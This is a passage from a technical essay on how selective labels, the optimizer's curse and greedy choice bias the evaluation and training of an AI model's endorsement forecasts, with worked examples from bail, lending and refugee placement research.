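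For the same reason, an operator can learn only a limited amount about a new predictor from an old log. Suppose the new predictor would have picked the same option as the old one in 80 percent of rounds, and those options averaged 70 percent endorsement. Its choices in the other 20 percent of rounds were never judged and could have averaged anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so its overall average is between 56 and 76 percent. The range is 20 points wide because 20 percent of its choices were not judged.

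### The bail problem

Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The standard example is bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City to train and test an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. When the algorithm would jail someone whom a judge released, the researchers can check what that person did. They can't do this when it would release someone whom a judge jailed, because that person had no chance to miss a court date.

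Even the observed outcomes are hard to interpret. The algorithm gave the 1 percent of defendants it ranked riskiest a 62.6 percent chance of missing a court date. Judges released almost half of this group, and 56.3 percent of those released missed one. These outcomes alone don't show whether the algorithm overestimated the risk or the judges released the safer defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues learned more by comparing lenient and strict judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their outcomes are on record. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more defendants than the most lenient fifth did. They could have chosen all the additional ones from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group. *The Selective Labels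 Problem* (2017) presents a general method that uses such differences between decision makers to compare them with a model.

Kleinberg and colleagues had to infer outcomes for jailed defendants from those of similar defendants whom judges had released in order to estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision. They estimated that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by 24.7 percent without jailing more people. The estimate assumes that judges had no useful information beyond the data. This is a strong assumption, but the results were similar under fairly extreme departures from it.

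An assistant that always carries out the top-ranked option leaves the operator without this kind of variation. Its log has one advantage over court records, because the forecasts fully determine the choice, with no hidden impressions involved. But the usual corrections for missing outcomes also require every case to have some chance of being observed, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, show what goes wrong when this condition fails. In their example, a system could show three items in six orders but always uses the same one. Inverse-probability weighting would then have to divide by zero for the other five.

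Tanaka and colleagues avoid this problem by using clicks. Users sometimes click on lower items in a ranked list, so the system learns something about items it didn't put first. An assistant that carries out one option without ever showing the others doesn't get this information.

### Comparing a new predictor with the old one

An operator can't fairly compare two predictors on choices that one of them made, even for the options that have outcomes. Suppose a new predictor for the overdue bill is exactly as accurate as the old one, with independent errors of the same size, and the operator scores both on the options that the old predictor ranked first.

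| | Average forecast for the chosen options | Average actual endorsement | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old predictor | 75.4% | 69.8% | 7.6 |
| New predictor | 69.8% | 69.8% | 6.0 |

The new predictor looks better calibrated and more accurate only because its errors did not affect which behavior was chosen. Once its own forecasts determine the choice, the highest ones will be 5.5 points too high.

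Banks have the same difficulty with scorecards, which rate how likely loan applicants are to repay. Hand and Adams (2011) showed this in *Selection Bias in Credit Scorecard Evaluation*, using loan data from a large British bank. They built an old scorecard with 6 variables and a new one with 15, then kept only the 80 percent of test customers whom the old one rated highest. For each scorecard, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen good customer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Among the selected customers, this probability was 0.633 for the old scorecard and 0.661 for the new one, but among all test customers the old scorecard was slightly better, at 0.681 to 0.676. The differences are small, but a bank that looked only at accepted customers would have replaced the better scorecard.

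Selection can also favor the existing system. Hand and Crowder (2012) describe this for credit accounts in *Overcoming selectivity bias in evaluating new fraud detection systems*. When the existing system detects fraud, the bank closes the account, so a new system can't catch the same fraud later. An operator therefore can't apply a standard discount to the new system's score.

One remedy is to compare the predictors only in rounds where both rank the same option first. This treats them alike, but it leaves out the rounds where their top choices differ, which are the only rounds where it matters which predictor the operator uses.

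A better remedy is to let each predictor choose in a random half of the rounds and compare the average endorsement of their choices. This also gives the difference in regret, because the best available option has the same endorsement on average in both halves and cancels when the operator subtracts one predictor's regret from the other's. For example, a predictor with 3-point errors would average 71.5 percent endorsement, and one with 6-point errors would average 69.8 percent. With panels of 100 people, the operator would need about 150 rounds with each predictor for that difference to reach two standard errors.

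Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for bail in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received an algorithm's risk assessment in a random selection of hearings. Nobody can calculate how often judges err, with or without the assessment, because nobody knows what the people they didn't release outright would have done. The difference between the two error rates can still be estimated, and it was not significant. For a system that made no decisions in the trial, such as the algorithm on its own, Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits. D'Amour (2025) shows in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that, with one live system for comparison, the gap between those limits is proportional to the share of cases that the untried system would accept and the live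 system rejected.

### Filling in the missing outcomes with a model

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) argue against using a model's predictions to evaluate choices. An operator would be doing this if they estimated the regret by training a second model on the log to predict the missing outcomes. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimate a model from data, use it to improve decisions, and report the size of the improvement. Of the 55 papers they found, 53 calculated the improvement from a model's predictions, and 35 of those used the same model that had picked the decisions. Twenty-five defended the practice by citing the model's accuracy, and seven by citing its calibration.

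Some researchers try to avoid the problem by *sample splitting*. They use one model to choose the behavior and another, trained on different data, to evaluate it, as in cross-fitting. This fails if both models make the same error.

Bastani and colleagues show this with a simple example, adapted here to endorsement. An assistant can act with any degree of independence from 0 to 1. Endorsement rises linearly from zero at a setting of 0 to 80 percent at 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. Someone collects a huge amount of data at randomly chosen settings and fits a straight line through the origin. The line is accurate, with a typical error of 4.6 points. But its highest prediction is 79.6 percent, at a setting of 1, where actual endorsement is zero. Any other large sample would give the same line, so an evaluation model trained on fresh data would make the same wrong prediction and appear to confirm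 it.

A more flexible model can fail as well. In another example from the same paper, refugees go to one of two towns, and a certain trait helps them find work equally in both. Nearly all the data come from the larger town, so they give little evidence about whether the trait helps everywhere or only there. Many models use *regularization*, a penalty on large effects that keeps their estimates stable. Here the penalty makes the model split the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model then wrongly predicts that people without the trait would do better in the small town. It makes the same prediction from almost any sample, yet its overall accuracy is excellent because so few people live in the small town. In a log of an assistant's choices, the options it rarely chose are like the small town.

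Bastani and colleagues then simulated a real proposal to use an algorithm to place refugees in American cities where they are likely to find work. Each simulated refugee's chance of employment depended on the person and on the city, but not on the combination. Since every city was also filled to capacity, no placement could raise the expected number employed. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to place 1,000 more among 43 locations. Gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the original proposal, predicted that employment would rise by around 60 percent when the true gain was zero. Two other types of model overstated the gain less, though their ranking changed under other settings.

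Published studies of refugee placement had reported gains of 22 to 75 percent. The simulation shows that the method can produce estimated gains of that size when there are none. Bastani and colleagues note that this doesn't show the published gains are false.

### The reply from the refugee researchers

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the researchers behind the original proposal before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* with estimates that don't rely on a model's predictions. The resettlement agency had placed refugees almost at random, so some happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. The researchers weighted each of these refugees' outcomes by one divided by the probability of that person's placement. The table compares the results with the model's estimates,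 in percentage points of employment. "Pooled" means the researchers treated the smallest locations as one.

| Data | Gain according to the model | Model-free gain | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Original, pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 | 4.2 to 31.1 |
| Updated | 8.4 | 4.3 | −7.0 to 15.7 |
| Updated, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 | −7.7 to 10.9 |

About a third of refugees were employed under the agency's own placements, so a gain of 13.2 percentage points is a relative increase of 39 percent. Bansak and colleagues ran ten versions of the comparison, which also varied how the algorithm assigned people and how they estimated the probabilities. The model-free gain was higher than the model's in six of them. The researchers conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original result.

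The estimates support them only weakly on the original data. An interval from −0.4 to 28.8 points is compatible with no gain and with twice the model's figure for the gain. On the updated data, one model-free estimate is about half the model's figure and another is about a fifth of it.

Bastani and colleagues show that estimates from model-based evaluation can include a gain that isn't real, and Bansak and colleagues find no sign that this happened here, so the two papers disagree less than it may seem. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models may not have had this problem because they pull predictions toward the average, as shrinkage does, and so understate the differences between locations. That is possible, but the regularized models in the simulation still overstated the gain, so pulling predictions toward the average doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Bansak and colleagues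 could check for a false gain because the agency's placement was nearly random, whereas an operator whose assistant always takes the top-ranked option has no such randomness to use.

### How many resolutions reveal a 5.5-point shortfall

The average shortfall, at least, needs no missing outcomes. How quickly an operator can detect it depends mostly on how many people judge each choice. Let *V* be the variance of the true shortfall from round to round, *e* the typical endorsement of a chosen option, and *m* the number of verdicts per choice. For the average shortfall to equal two standard errors, the operator needs

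number of rounds = 4 × (*V* + *e*(1 − *e*)/*m*) / (shortfall)².

In the overdue-bill example, *V* is about 27 squared points and *e*(1 − *e*) is about 2,070. Disagreement among people is therefore far larger than everything else when each choice gets one yes-or-no verdict, but it adds only about 21 with panels of 100.

| Verdicts per choice | Rounds needed | Verdicts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 280 |
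| 10 | 31 | 310 |
| 100 | 7 | 700 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 |

Large panels give an answer after fewer rounds but need more people. If each verdict takes a day of deliberation and the assistant handles thousands of requests, single verdicts on many choices are the better use of people's time, though they don't reveal much about any one choice.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The forecast errors in different rounds are independent. If the predictor misjudges the public's general attitude, the same error affects every round. An error of this kind with a standard deviation of 3 points would keep the uncertainty from ever falling below 3 points.
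- Each round has a new random panel from the stated group, and every verdict arrives.
- The operator fixes the number of rounds in advance. Someone who checks after every round and stops as soon as the gap reaches two standard errors will raise too many false alarms.
- An even chance of detection is good enough. If the true shortfall is 5.5 points, random variation will put the measured one below two standard errors about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the operator needs about 560 single verdicts or 13 panels of 100.

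With only seven rounds, the operator also has a poor estimate of the variation between rounds, so the threshold should be about 2.4 standard errors instead of 2.

Smaller shortfalls take far more data to detect. An operator who has corrected the forecasts and wants to know whether a shortfall of 1 point remains needs about 8,400 single verdicts or 175 panels of 100.

### Other causes of a gap

A shortfall of 5.5 points in the log could have causes other than the optimizer's curse. The forecasts may have been too high for every option, or the public may have changed its mind. Other causes can hide a real shortfall. All these causes differ in how the shortfall varies with the number of options and with the top option's lead over the runner-up. The table shows how many points each cause would add to the measured shortfall in the overdue-bill example. All the figures except the one for selection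 are invented.

| Cause | 2 options | 10 options | 100 options | When the lead is larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among noisy forecasts | 2.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 | Larger |
| Every forecast is 5 points too high | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Same |
| Approval of every option falls by 5 points before resolution | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Same |
| Opinions of each option move a tenth of the way back to the average | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | Larger |
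| People come to favor what the assistant did, by 3 points | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | Same, or closer to zero |
| 90 percent of those who approve respond, but only 60 percent of those who disapprove | −8.8 | −7.8 | −6.6 | Slightly closer to zero |

The chosen option's shortfall tends to be larger when its forecast leads by more. If the other nine forecasts stay the same, each extra point of lead adds 0.36 points to the expected shortfall. The shortfall averages about 4 points when the top two forecasts are tied and about 7 points when the lead is 10 points. An option with a large lead is more likely to be the best one, but its raw forecast also needs a larger correction.

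The operator can separate the effect of selection from causes that affect every list equally by shortening lists at random before the system ranks the options. The shortfall from selection should rise in proportion to the expected maximum *M*ₙ, which is zero for a single option, so any gap in one-option lists has another cause. With panels of 100, about 35 rounds with two options and 35 with ten are enough to put the expected difference of 3.5 points two standard errors from zero. However, choices from two options receive about 6 points less endorsement than choices from ten. Comparing lists that already differ in length avoids this loss but is less reliable, because requests with many options may be unlike requests with few.

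#### General optimism

A language model may lean toward approval or disapproval whatever the behavior, and the direction isn't predictable. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favor answering yes and others strongly favor no. The models were answering logic questions, not forecasting endorsement, but the finding is another reason to recheck the bias of each new predictor.

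The panel may also be biased. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10 percent for people's tendency to agree with any assertion in a survey question. If the panel agrees too readily, or the predictor is too pessimistic, either bias can cancel the effect of selection. Suppose all forecasts are 5.5 points too low. With ten options, the log shows no average shortfall, so the predictor appears calibrated for its highest forecasts. With two options, the chosen behavior does 3.5 points better than forecast on average, and with a hundred it does 3.5 points worse.

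A predictor may be too optimistic about only one kind of option. If it overrates every behavior that involves asking the user first, those behaviors will rank first too often. The gap between forecast and actual endorsement then grows with the number of options, as the gap caused by selection does, even though the predictor makes the same error in every round. Comparing the gap across different kinds of chosen behavior can reveal this bias.

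#### Changed values

People's values can change between the forecast and the resolution. If a scandal makes the public less tolerant of AI assistants, approval of every option falls, and the resulting gap between forecast and actual approval doesn't depend on the list of options. Unlike a constant bias in the predictor, this gap should appear suddenly, in all the rounds that resolve after the scandal.

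Changes in values that are specific to each option are harder to recognize. If they are unpredictable and average zero, they make single rounds noisier without adding to the average shortfall. But unusually popular behaviors may lose support as their novelty wears off. The top-ranked option is usually one of the popular ones, so this loss grows with the number of options and with the lead, as the shortfall from selection does. The operator can distinguish the two by polling one random panel when the assistant acts and another at the planned resolution. The shortfall from selection already appears in the first poll, and only a change in values can make it larger in the second.

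#### Approval that follows the choice

People may come to like an option because someone chose it for them. Psychologists have studied a similar effect for more than 50 years with the *free-choice paradigm*. Participants rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. But Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, warn that these experiments have a serious flaw, identified earlier by Chen and Risen, that is closely related to the optimizer's curse. If ratings are noisy, a person's choice is further evidence of what they liked all along, so the chosen item will tend to score higher the second time even if no preference has changed.

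*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* gives other evidence that people adopt choices as their own. It describes an experiment in which participants picked their favorite jam and the experimenters secretly switched it. Participants then justified a choice they had never made, believing they had made it. A panel that judges what an assistant did for a stranger has less reason to defend the choice, so the effect is probably stronger among the assistant's own users.

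If people get used to what the assistant did, the effect should be about the same for any number of options and any lead. If they are resolving doubts about a difficult choice, the effect should be strongest when the options are close, so the measured shortfall would increase with the lead. The operator can measure the effect directly by telling a random half of the panel that the assistant carried out the behavior and describing it to the other half as a possibility. This detects only the effect of knowing about the choice. The operator would have to compare users who experienced the behavior with similar users who did not to find the effect of living with it.

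Approval of this kind also makes regret harder to measure. An unchosen option might have gained the same 3 points if the assistant had carried it out. A panel that compares the chosen behavior with hypothetical alternatives would then make the system's choices look better than they were.

#### Verdicts that never arrive

Some panel members drop out, and some rounds never resolve. If this happens at random, the operator loses precision but the average shortfall stays the same. If people who disapprove are less likely to respond, as in the last row of the table, true endorsement of 70 percent appears as 78 percent, which is enough to turn a shortfall of 5.5 points into an apparent surplus. The distortion is a little smaller for long lists because fewer people disapprove of the chosen options. If angry people respond more readily than satisfied ones, the distortion reverses.

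The operator can calculate how much the missing verdicts could change the panel's endorsement. If 80 of 100 panel members respond and 56 of them approve, the endorsement is between 56 and 76 percent. In the overdue-bill example, there would still be a shortfall even if every missing person approved, as long as fewer than about 18 percent of verdicts were missing. This ignores sampling error, so in practice the limit is lower.

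Missing rounds can also distort the log. An operator who cancels an action after early complaints may never ask a panel about it, so the log lacks the worst failures. If the assistant refers close calls to a person, the log lacks the rounds with small leads. The remaining rounds have larger leads, so their average shortfall is larger than it would be if the assistant always acted on its own.

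## Training a predictor on chosen behaviors alone

An operator can use the outcomes in the log to train the predictor as well as to score it. Training corrects the forecasts for behaviors that the system chooses, so the shortfall shrinks. But if the predictor underrates a behavior so much that the system never tries it, the log will contain no outcome that could correct that forecast.

### Forecast, wait, score, update

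In 2026 several groups trained language models to forecast by rewarding them after the outcomes arrived. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, ran the loop live every day:

1. At 20:00, the model receives 500 yes-or-no questions about events due the next day. It searches the web and gives a probability for each question, four separate times.
2. At 20:30 the next day, a program looks up the outcomes.
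3. Each forecast earns a reward equal to its Brier score with the sign reversed.
4. A training step makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

After eight days, three small open models were generally more accurate and better calibrated than at the start.

Other groups avoid waiting for outcomes by using past events that the model cannot know about and hiding all later news from it. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 5,120 such events, rewarding it with the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error halved. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and cut the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128.

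A single outcome can be used to score several forecasts. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. Training on several dates worked better than training on one. An operator could likewise use a June poll to score forecasts from March, April and May, which helps when verdicts are expensive to collect. But all of those forecasts would still be about the one behavior the assistant carried out.

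Ye and colleagues also warn about a common training setting. The usual method subtracts the average reward for a group of answers from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. They show that this division can change the probability the model learns to report. For example, suppose 70 percent of people endorse a behavior, each reward depends on one person's yes-or-no verdict, and the predictor's answers are all close to 70 percent. Their formula then gives a target of about 84 percent, and the target rises further as the forecasts do. Training would push forecasts for popular options too high and create a shortfall of its own. Leaving out the division avoids the problem.

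In all of these projects, the model's forecasts did not affect the events. Han and colleagues had to drop an average of 36 percent of their questions because no outcome was available on time, but this was due to late reports and postponed events, not the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues say they did not test feedback loops in deployment. An assistant that acts on its forecasts has such a loop, because its forecasts determine which outcomes are missing.

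### When chosen cases are enough

Missing outcomes do no harm if the predictor's inputs include everything that determined the choice. Write *x* for those inputs. Then

average of *e*, given *x* and that the system chose the option = average of *e*, given *x*.

Statisticians call such outcomes *missing at random* given *x*. The system may choose only options that look popular, but among options that give the predictor the same input *x*, the chosen ones are on average no better or worse than the rest.

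The overdue-bill example with independent options meets this condition. An operator who fits a line predicting endorsement from the raw forecast gets the same line from the winners alone as from all options. This recalibration is sound where winners exist, but 95 percent of winning forecasts lie between 65 and 88 percent. Half of all options have forecasts below 60 percent, and such an option wins about one round in a thousand. For those options, the operator is assuming that the line stays straight.

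The condition covers the whole list, because an option's rank also depends on the other nine forecasts. Suppose half of the variance in true endorsement is shared by all the options for a request. A line fitted to winners, using only each winner's own forecast, then predicts 56 percent endorsement for an option with a raw forecast of 60 percent, but such options average 60 percent. The line predicts too low because winners' forecasts overestimate endorsement by more than those of other options with the same forecast, and it wrongly applies the winners' correction to every option. Adding the list's average forecast as an input solves this.

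### A veto based on information the predictor lacks

The condition fails if a person can veto the top-ranked option based on information the predictor lacks. Suppose the top-ranked option is to pay a bill at once. In half of all cases the payment is harmless, and 74 percent of people would endorse it. In the other half it would overdraw the account, and only 50 percent would endorse it. The account balance isn't among the predictor's inputs, but a human reviewer can see it and blocks four in five of the harmful payments.

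| | Share of all cases | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, carried out | 50% | 74% |
| Harmful, carried out | 10% | 50% |
| Harmful, vetoed | 40% | 50%, never measured |

The payments that go ahead average 70 percent endorsement, so the predictor learns to forecast 70 percent. This forecast is correct as long as the reviewer stays. If the operator sees the excellent record and removes the reviewer, endorsement drops to 62 percent.

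*Missing at random* also isn't enough by itself. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also assumes *strict overlap*, a stricter form of the earlier requirement that every case have some chance of being observed. Under both conditions, the data determine the answer. When the decision maker sees unrecorded information, the paper obtains only upper and lower limits, and only for certain measures of error.

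Several reviewers can narrow such limits if the operator assigns cases to them at random. With the reviewer in the table, 40 percent of outcomes are missing, so average endorsement could be from 42 to 82 percent. A more lenient reviewer who blocks one in five harmful payments leaves 10 percent missing, which narrows the limits to 57 and 67 percent. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves, under its assumptions, that the most lenient decision maker gives the best lower limit. A simpler remedy is to record the reason for each veto and give it to the predictor as an input.

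### Models that are too simple

Even if outcomes are missing at random, a simple model may be unable to fit every option, so it fits the winners well and the rest poorly. Suppose average endorsement is 50 percent for options with a raw forecast of 45 percent, 69 percent for a forecast of 75, and 71 percent for a forecast of 85. A straight line through the last two points, where nearly all the winners are, predicts 63 percent for options forecast at 45. That is 13 points too high, and more data from winners won't reduce the error.

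*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates a bank with this problem. The bank needs at least 70 percent of its borrowers to repay. It first lends only to applicants above a cutoff credit score, then fits a regularized model to their repayments and uses the model to choose later borrowers. When the initial cutoff was 650 or more, on a scale up to 820, the resulting rule was essentially useless, however much data the bank had collected. Lower cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal lending.

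A correct model can fail too. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) studies a learner that sees outcomes only for the cases it accepts. In the paper's example, a tenth of the cases belong to a group that shares no features with the others and is just good enough to accept. The learner starts with a random sample that includes some of these cases, but noise in that sample can put its estimate for the group slightly below the cutoff. The learner then rejects the whole group and may never collect the outcomes that would correct the estimate, so its total loss keeps growing.

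### Two options and a permanent loss

The same thing can happen when an assistant chooses between just two options each time it receives a certain request. Option A has a forecast endorsement of 76 percent and a true endorsement of 70 percent. Option B has a forecast of 66 percent and a true endorsement of 74 percent. Suppose each training update closes half the gap between the chosen option's forecast and its outcome.

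| Round | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Chosen | Endorsement | Shortfall in points | Regret in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 66% | A | 70% | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 73% | 66% | A | 70% | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 71.5% | 66% | A | 70% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 70% | 66% | A | 70% | 0 | 4 |

Training brings A's forecast down to 70 percent, which is still higher than B's 66, so the assistant never tries B. The forecasts for chosen behaviors become perfectly calibrated, but in every round the assistant gets 4 points less endorsement than B would have earned.

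Now suppose that A is worse, with a true endorsement of only 62 percent.

| Round | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Chosen | Endorsement | Shortfall in points | Regret in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 66% | A | 62% | 14 | 12 |
| 2 | 69% | 66% | A | 62% | 7 | 12 |
| 3 | 65.5% | 66% | B | 74% | −8 | 0 |
| 4 | 65.5% | 70% | B | 74% | −4 | 0 |
| 10 | 65.5% | 73.9% | B | 74% | −0.1 | 0 |

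After two rounds, A's forecast drops below B's and the assistant switches. Because A was worse, the users are better off in the long run, and from the seventh round on, total endorsement is higher than if A had been at 70 percent.

When outcomes are exact and training changes only the chosen option's forecast, each option can be scored by its initial forecast or its true endorsement, whichever is lower. The system settles on the option with the highest score. In the first case, A scores 70 and B scores 66, so it settles on A. In the second, A scores 62 and B scores 66, so it settles on B.

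Under this rule, training on chosen outcomes usually helps. Suppose the assistant faces the same ten options for the overdue bill in every round. With the raw forecasts, average endorsement rises from 69.8 percent to 71.7 percent by the time the assistant settles on an option, and average regret falls from 2.5 points to 0.6. If the operator shrinks the forecasts before the first round, average endorsement settles at 71.2 percent, leaving a permanent regret of 1.1 points. The highest raw forecasts are inflated, so they drop further after a trial than shrunken ones do, and the assistant tries more options. Shrinkage reduces this inflation but makes the assistant more likely to stay with an early choice.

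#### When training on A also changes B

A language model doesn't store a separate forecast for each option, so training on A may also move its forecast for B. This helps if both forecasts are too high for the same reason, but it does harm in this example. Suppose half of every correction to A carries over to B. In the second case, A's forecast falls toward 62 percent and B's toward 59. The assistant never switches, so it loses 12 points in every round instead of only the first two.

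#### Noisy verdicts

Sampling error can lead the assistant to try B by accident. With panels of 50 people, A's measured endorsement varies around 70 percent with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If each update still closes half the gap, A's forecast has a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so it will soon fall below 66 and the assistant will try B. If the predictor instead averages all of A's past outcomes, A's forecast is more accurate, with a standard deviation that falls to 2 points after ten rounds and keeps shrinking. An accidental switch then becomes unlikely, so the loss is more likely to persist.

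#### Decoys

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out when this kind of trap exists in *bandit problems*, in which a learner chooses repeatedly and sees a result only for the option it picks. A *greedy* learner always picks the option that currently looks best.

Greedy choice succeeds in the long run if learning a worse option's true value is always enough to show that it is worse. For example, if the endorsements of A and B were known to add up to 144 percent, measuring A at 70 percent would imply that B is at 74. Without that constraint, the same measurement is also consistent with B being at 66 percent. Slivkins and colleagues call this alternative a *decoy*, because A would be the best choice in it and the results of choosing A never contradict it. When a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one noisy result per option has some chance,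 possibly very small, of choosing the worse option forever.

Decoys turned out to be common. Greedy choice fails for almost all cases of several standard problems, including those where value is a linear function of an option's features. It can succeed when circumstances vary enough from round to round and the model has a simple, correct form. Varied requests therefore help the assistant. If B ranks first for some other users, their verdicts provide evidence about B that the predictor may be able to apply here.

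This trap differs from the lock-in that Hu and Tang suspected in their self-improvement loops, where the current instruction kept its lucky score. Here new outcomes correct A's luckily high forecast, but B's unluckily low forecast remains. The trap can occur even when the predictor is entirely honest and has no incentive to steer the choice.

### Learning to decide under selective labels

Research on the selective labels problem in lending and bail also covers how to learn a *policy*, a rule for making decisions. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a fixed cutoff can't be relied on to find the best policy. Suppose a bank starts with an overly strict rule and changes it only when it finds mistakes in its own data. If everyone it accepts repays, it sees no mistakes and keeps rejecting the same people. Policies that give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance can get arbitrarily close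 to the best one.

The best policy also changes over time. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, weighed the losses from learning against its later benefits. In the simplest case, where applicants have no distinguishing features, the best policy is a cutoff that becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. Early on, a decision maker should accept some cases that look slightly unprofitable, because their outcomes will improve many later decisions. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) considers a decision maker who cares only about the average result over an unlimited future. For that decision maker, the best policies never reduce the chance of acceptance to zero.

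By this reasoning, even though B's forecast is 10 points lower, an assistant should try B at some point if it expects to handle the same request thousands of times, but not if it will handle the request only twice.

### Averages that are too low and averages that are too high

An operator might ignore the forecasts and average the past outcomes for each behavior. These averages are biased too, because good early results lead to more trials than bad ones do.

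Suppose one person judges A and another judges B. A third person then judges whichever did better, or A if they tied. True endorsement is still 70 percent for A and 74 for B. A formula from Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, gives the average result over many repetitions of this trial. A's measured endorsement averages 62.2 percent, 7.8 points too low, and B's averages 71.1 percent, 2.9 points too low.

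Nie and colleagues prove that this bias is never positive for any option if the selection method meets two conditions. A better record must never make an option less likely to be picked, and when an option isn't picked, its results must not affect which other option is picked. Greedy choice and several more sophisticated methods meet both conditions. The bias arises because an option with a lucky start gets more verdicts, which pull its average back toward the truth, while an option with an unlucky start gets fewer, so its average tends to stay low. If greedy choice gets stuck on a worse option, the average for the best one can stay too low however long the log becomes.

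Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, reconcile this downward bias with the optimizer's curse, in which estimates are too high. For an option that the analyst named in advance, sampling the better-looking options more often biases the average downward. Picking an option because its average is the highest biases that average upward, as does stopping the trial when the results look good. When several of these effects are present, the total bias can be upward or downward, so they consider the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading.

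Both biases appear in the trial with three verdicts. If the operator ends by picking the option with the higher average, with ties going to A, the picked option's measured approval averages 89.3 percent. Its true endorsement averages 71.5 percent, so the estimate is 17.8 points too high on average, even though the averages for A and B are each too low.

Shin and colleagues also derive a formula for the bias of an option named in advance:

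bias = −(covariance of the option's average and its number of trials) / (expected number of trials).

The bias comes from dividing by a number of verdicts that depends on the results. An operator who runs many separate copies of the trial can avoid it by pooling the verdicts. Averaging the copies' averages gives 62.2 percent for A, but dividing all approvals of A by all verdicts on A gives 70 percent. The bias in each option's average doesn't affect the average shortfall in the log, which counts every round once.

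### The hot-stove effect

Researchers who study how people and organizations learn call the downward bias the *hot-stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then never sits on a cold one either. The bias persists because people find out they were wrong about an option only if they pick it, and they avoid the options they have underestimated. Denrell and March introduced the term in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). March also co-wrote the 1984 paper on postdecision surprise, which describes the opposite error, overestimating the option one picks.

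Trying something less often after bad results can bias its estimate downward, even if the learner never avoids it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries something twice, then ten more times if the average was good but only once more if it was bad. When the true value is zero and single results have a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is 0.141 too low, and about 59 percent of such learners end up with an average below zero. For panel results with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the same pattern of trials would make measured endorsement 0.9 points too low on average.

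A Bayesian predictor with a correct prior doesn't have this bias on average. But Denrell proves that, with normal distributions, most such predictors still end up with estimates below the prior's mean, balanced by a minority whose estimates are further above it. A system can therefore reason correctly and still neglect good options, because its errors cancel only across many options or many systems.

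### Signs to watch for

**The shortfall can disappear without endorsement rising.** In the first A and B case, the shortfall fell from 6 points to zero while endorsement stayed at 70 percent. In the second, the shortfall also fell to zero, but endorsement rose from 62 to 74 percent. An operator should therefore plot endorsement next to the shortfall, because a falling shortfall alone may only mean that the forecasts have dropped to match actual endorsement.

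**The system chooses fewer kinds of behavior.** A convenient measure of the range is one divided by the sum of the squares of each behavior's share of the choices. If the assistant uses four behaviors equally often, the result is 4. If it uses one of them 91 percent of the time and the others 3 percent each, the result is 1.2. A narrowing range could mean that the system has found the best behavior or that it has stopped trying others.

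**The other forecasts go stale.** For each kind of behavior, the operator should record the number of outcomes and the date of the latest one. The operator can't reliably tell from the forecasts which ones are stale, because training on A can keep changing the forecast for B without any new evidence about B. Stale forecasts can also be too high. In the second case, A's forecast stays at 65.5 percent although its true endorsement is 62 percent. If B's endorsement later fell to 64 percent, the assistant would go back to A and lose another 2 points until new outcomes corrected the forecast.

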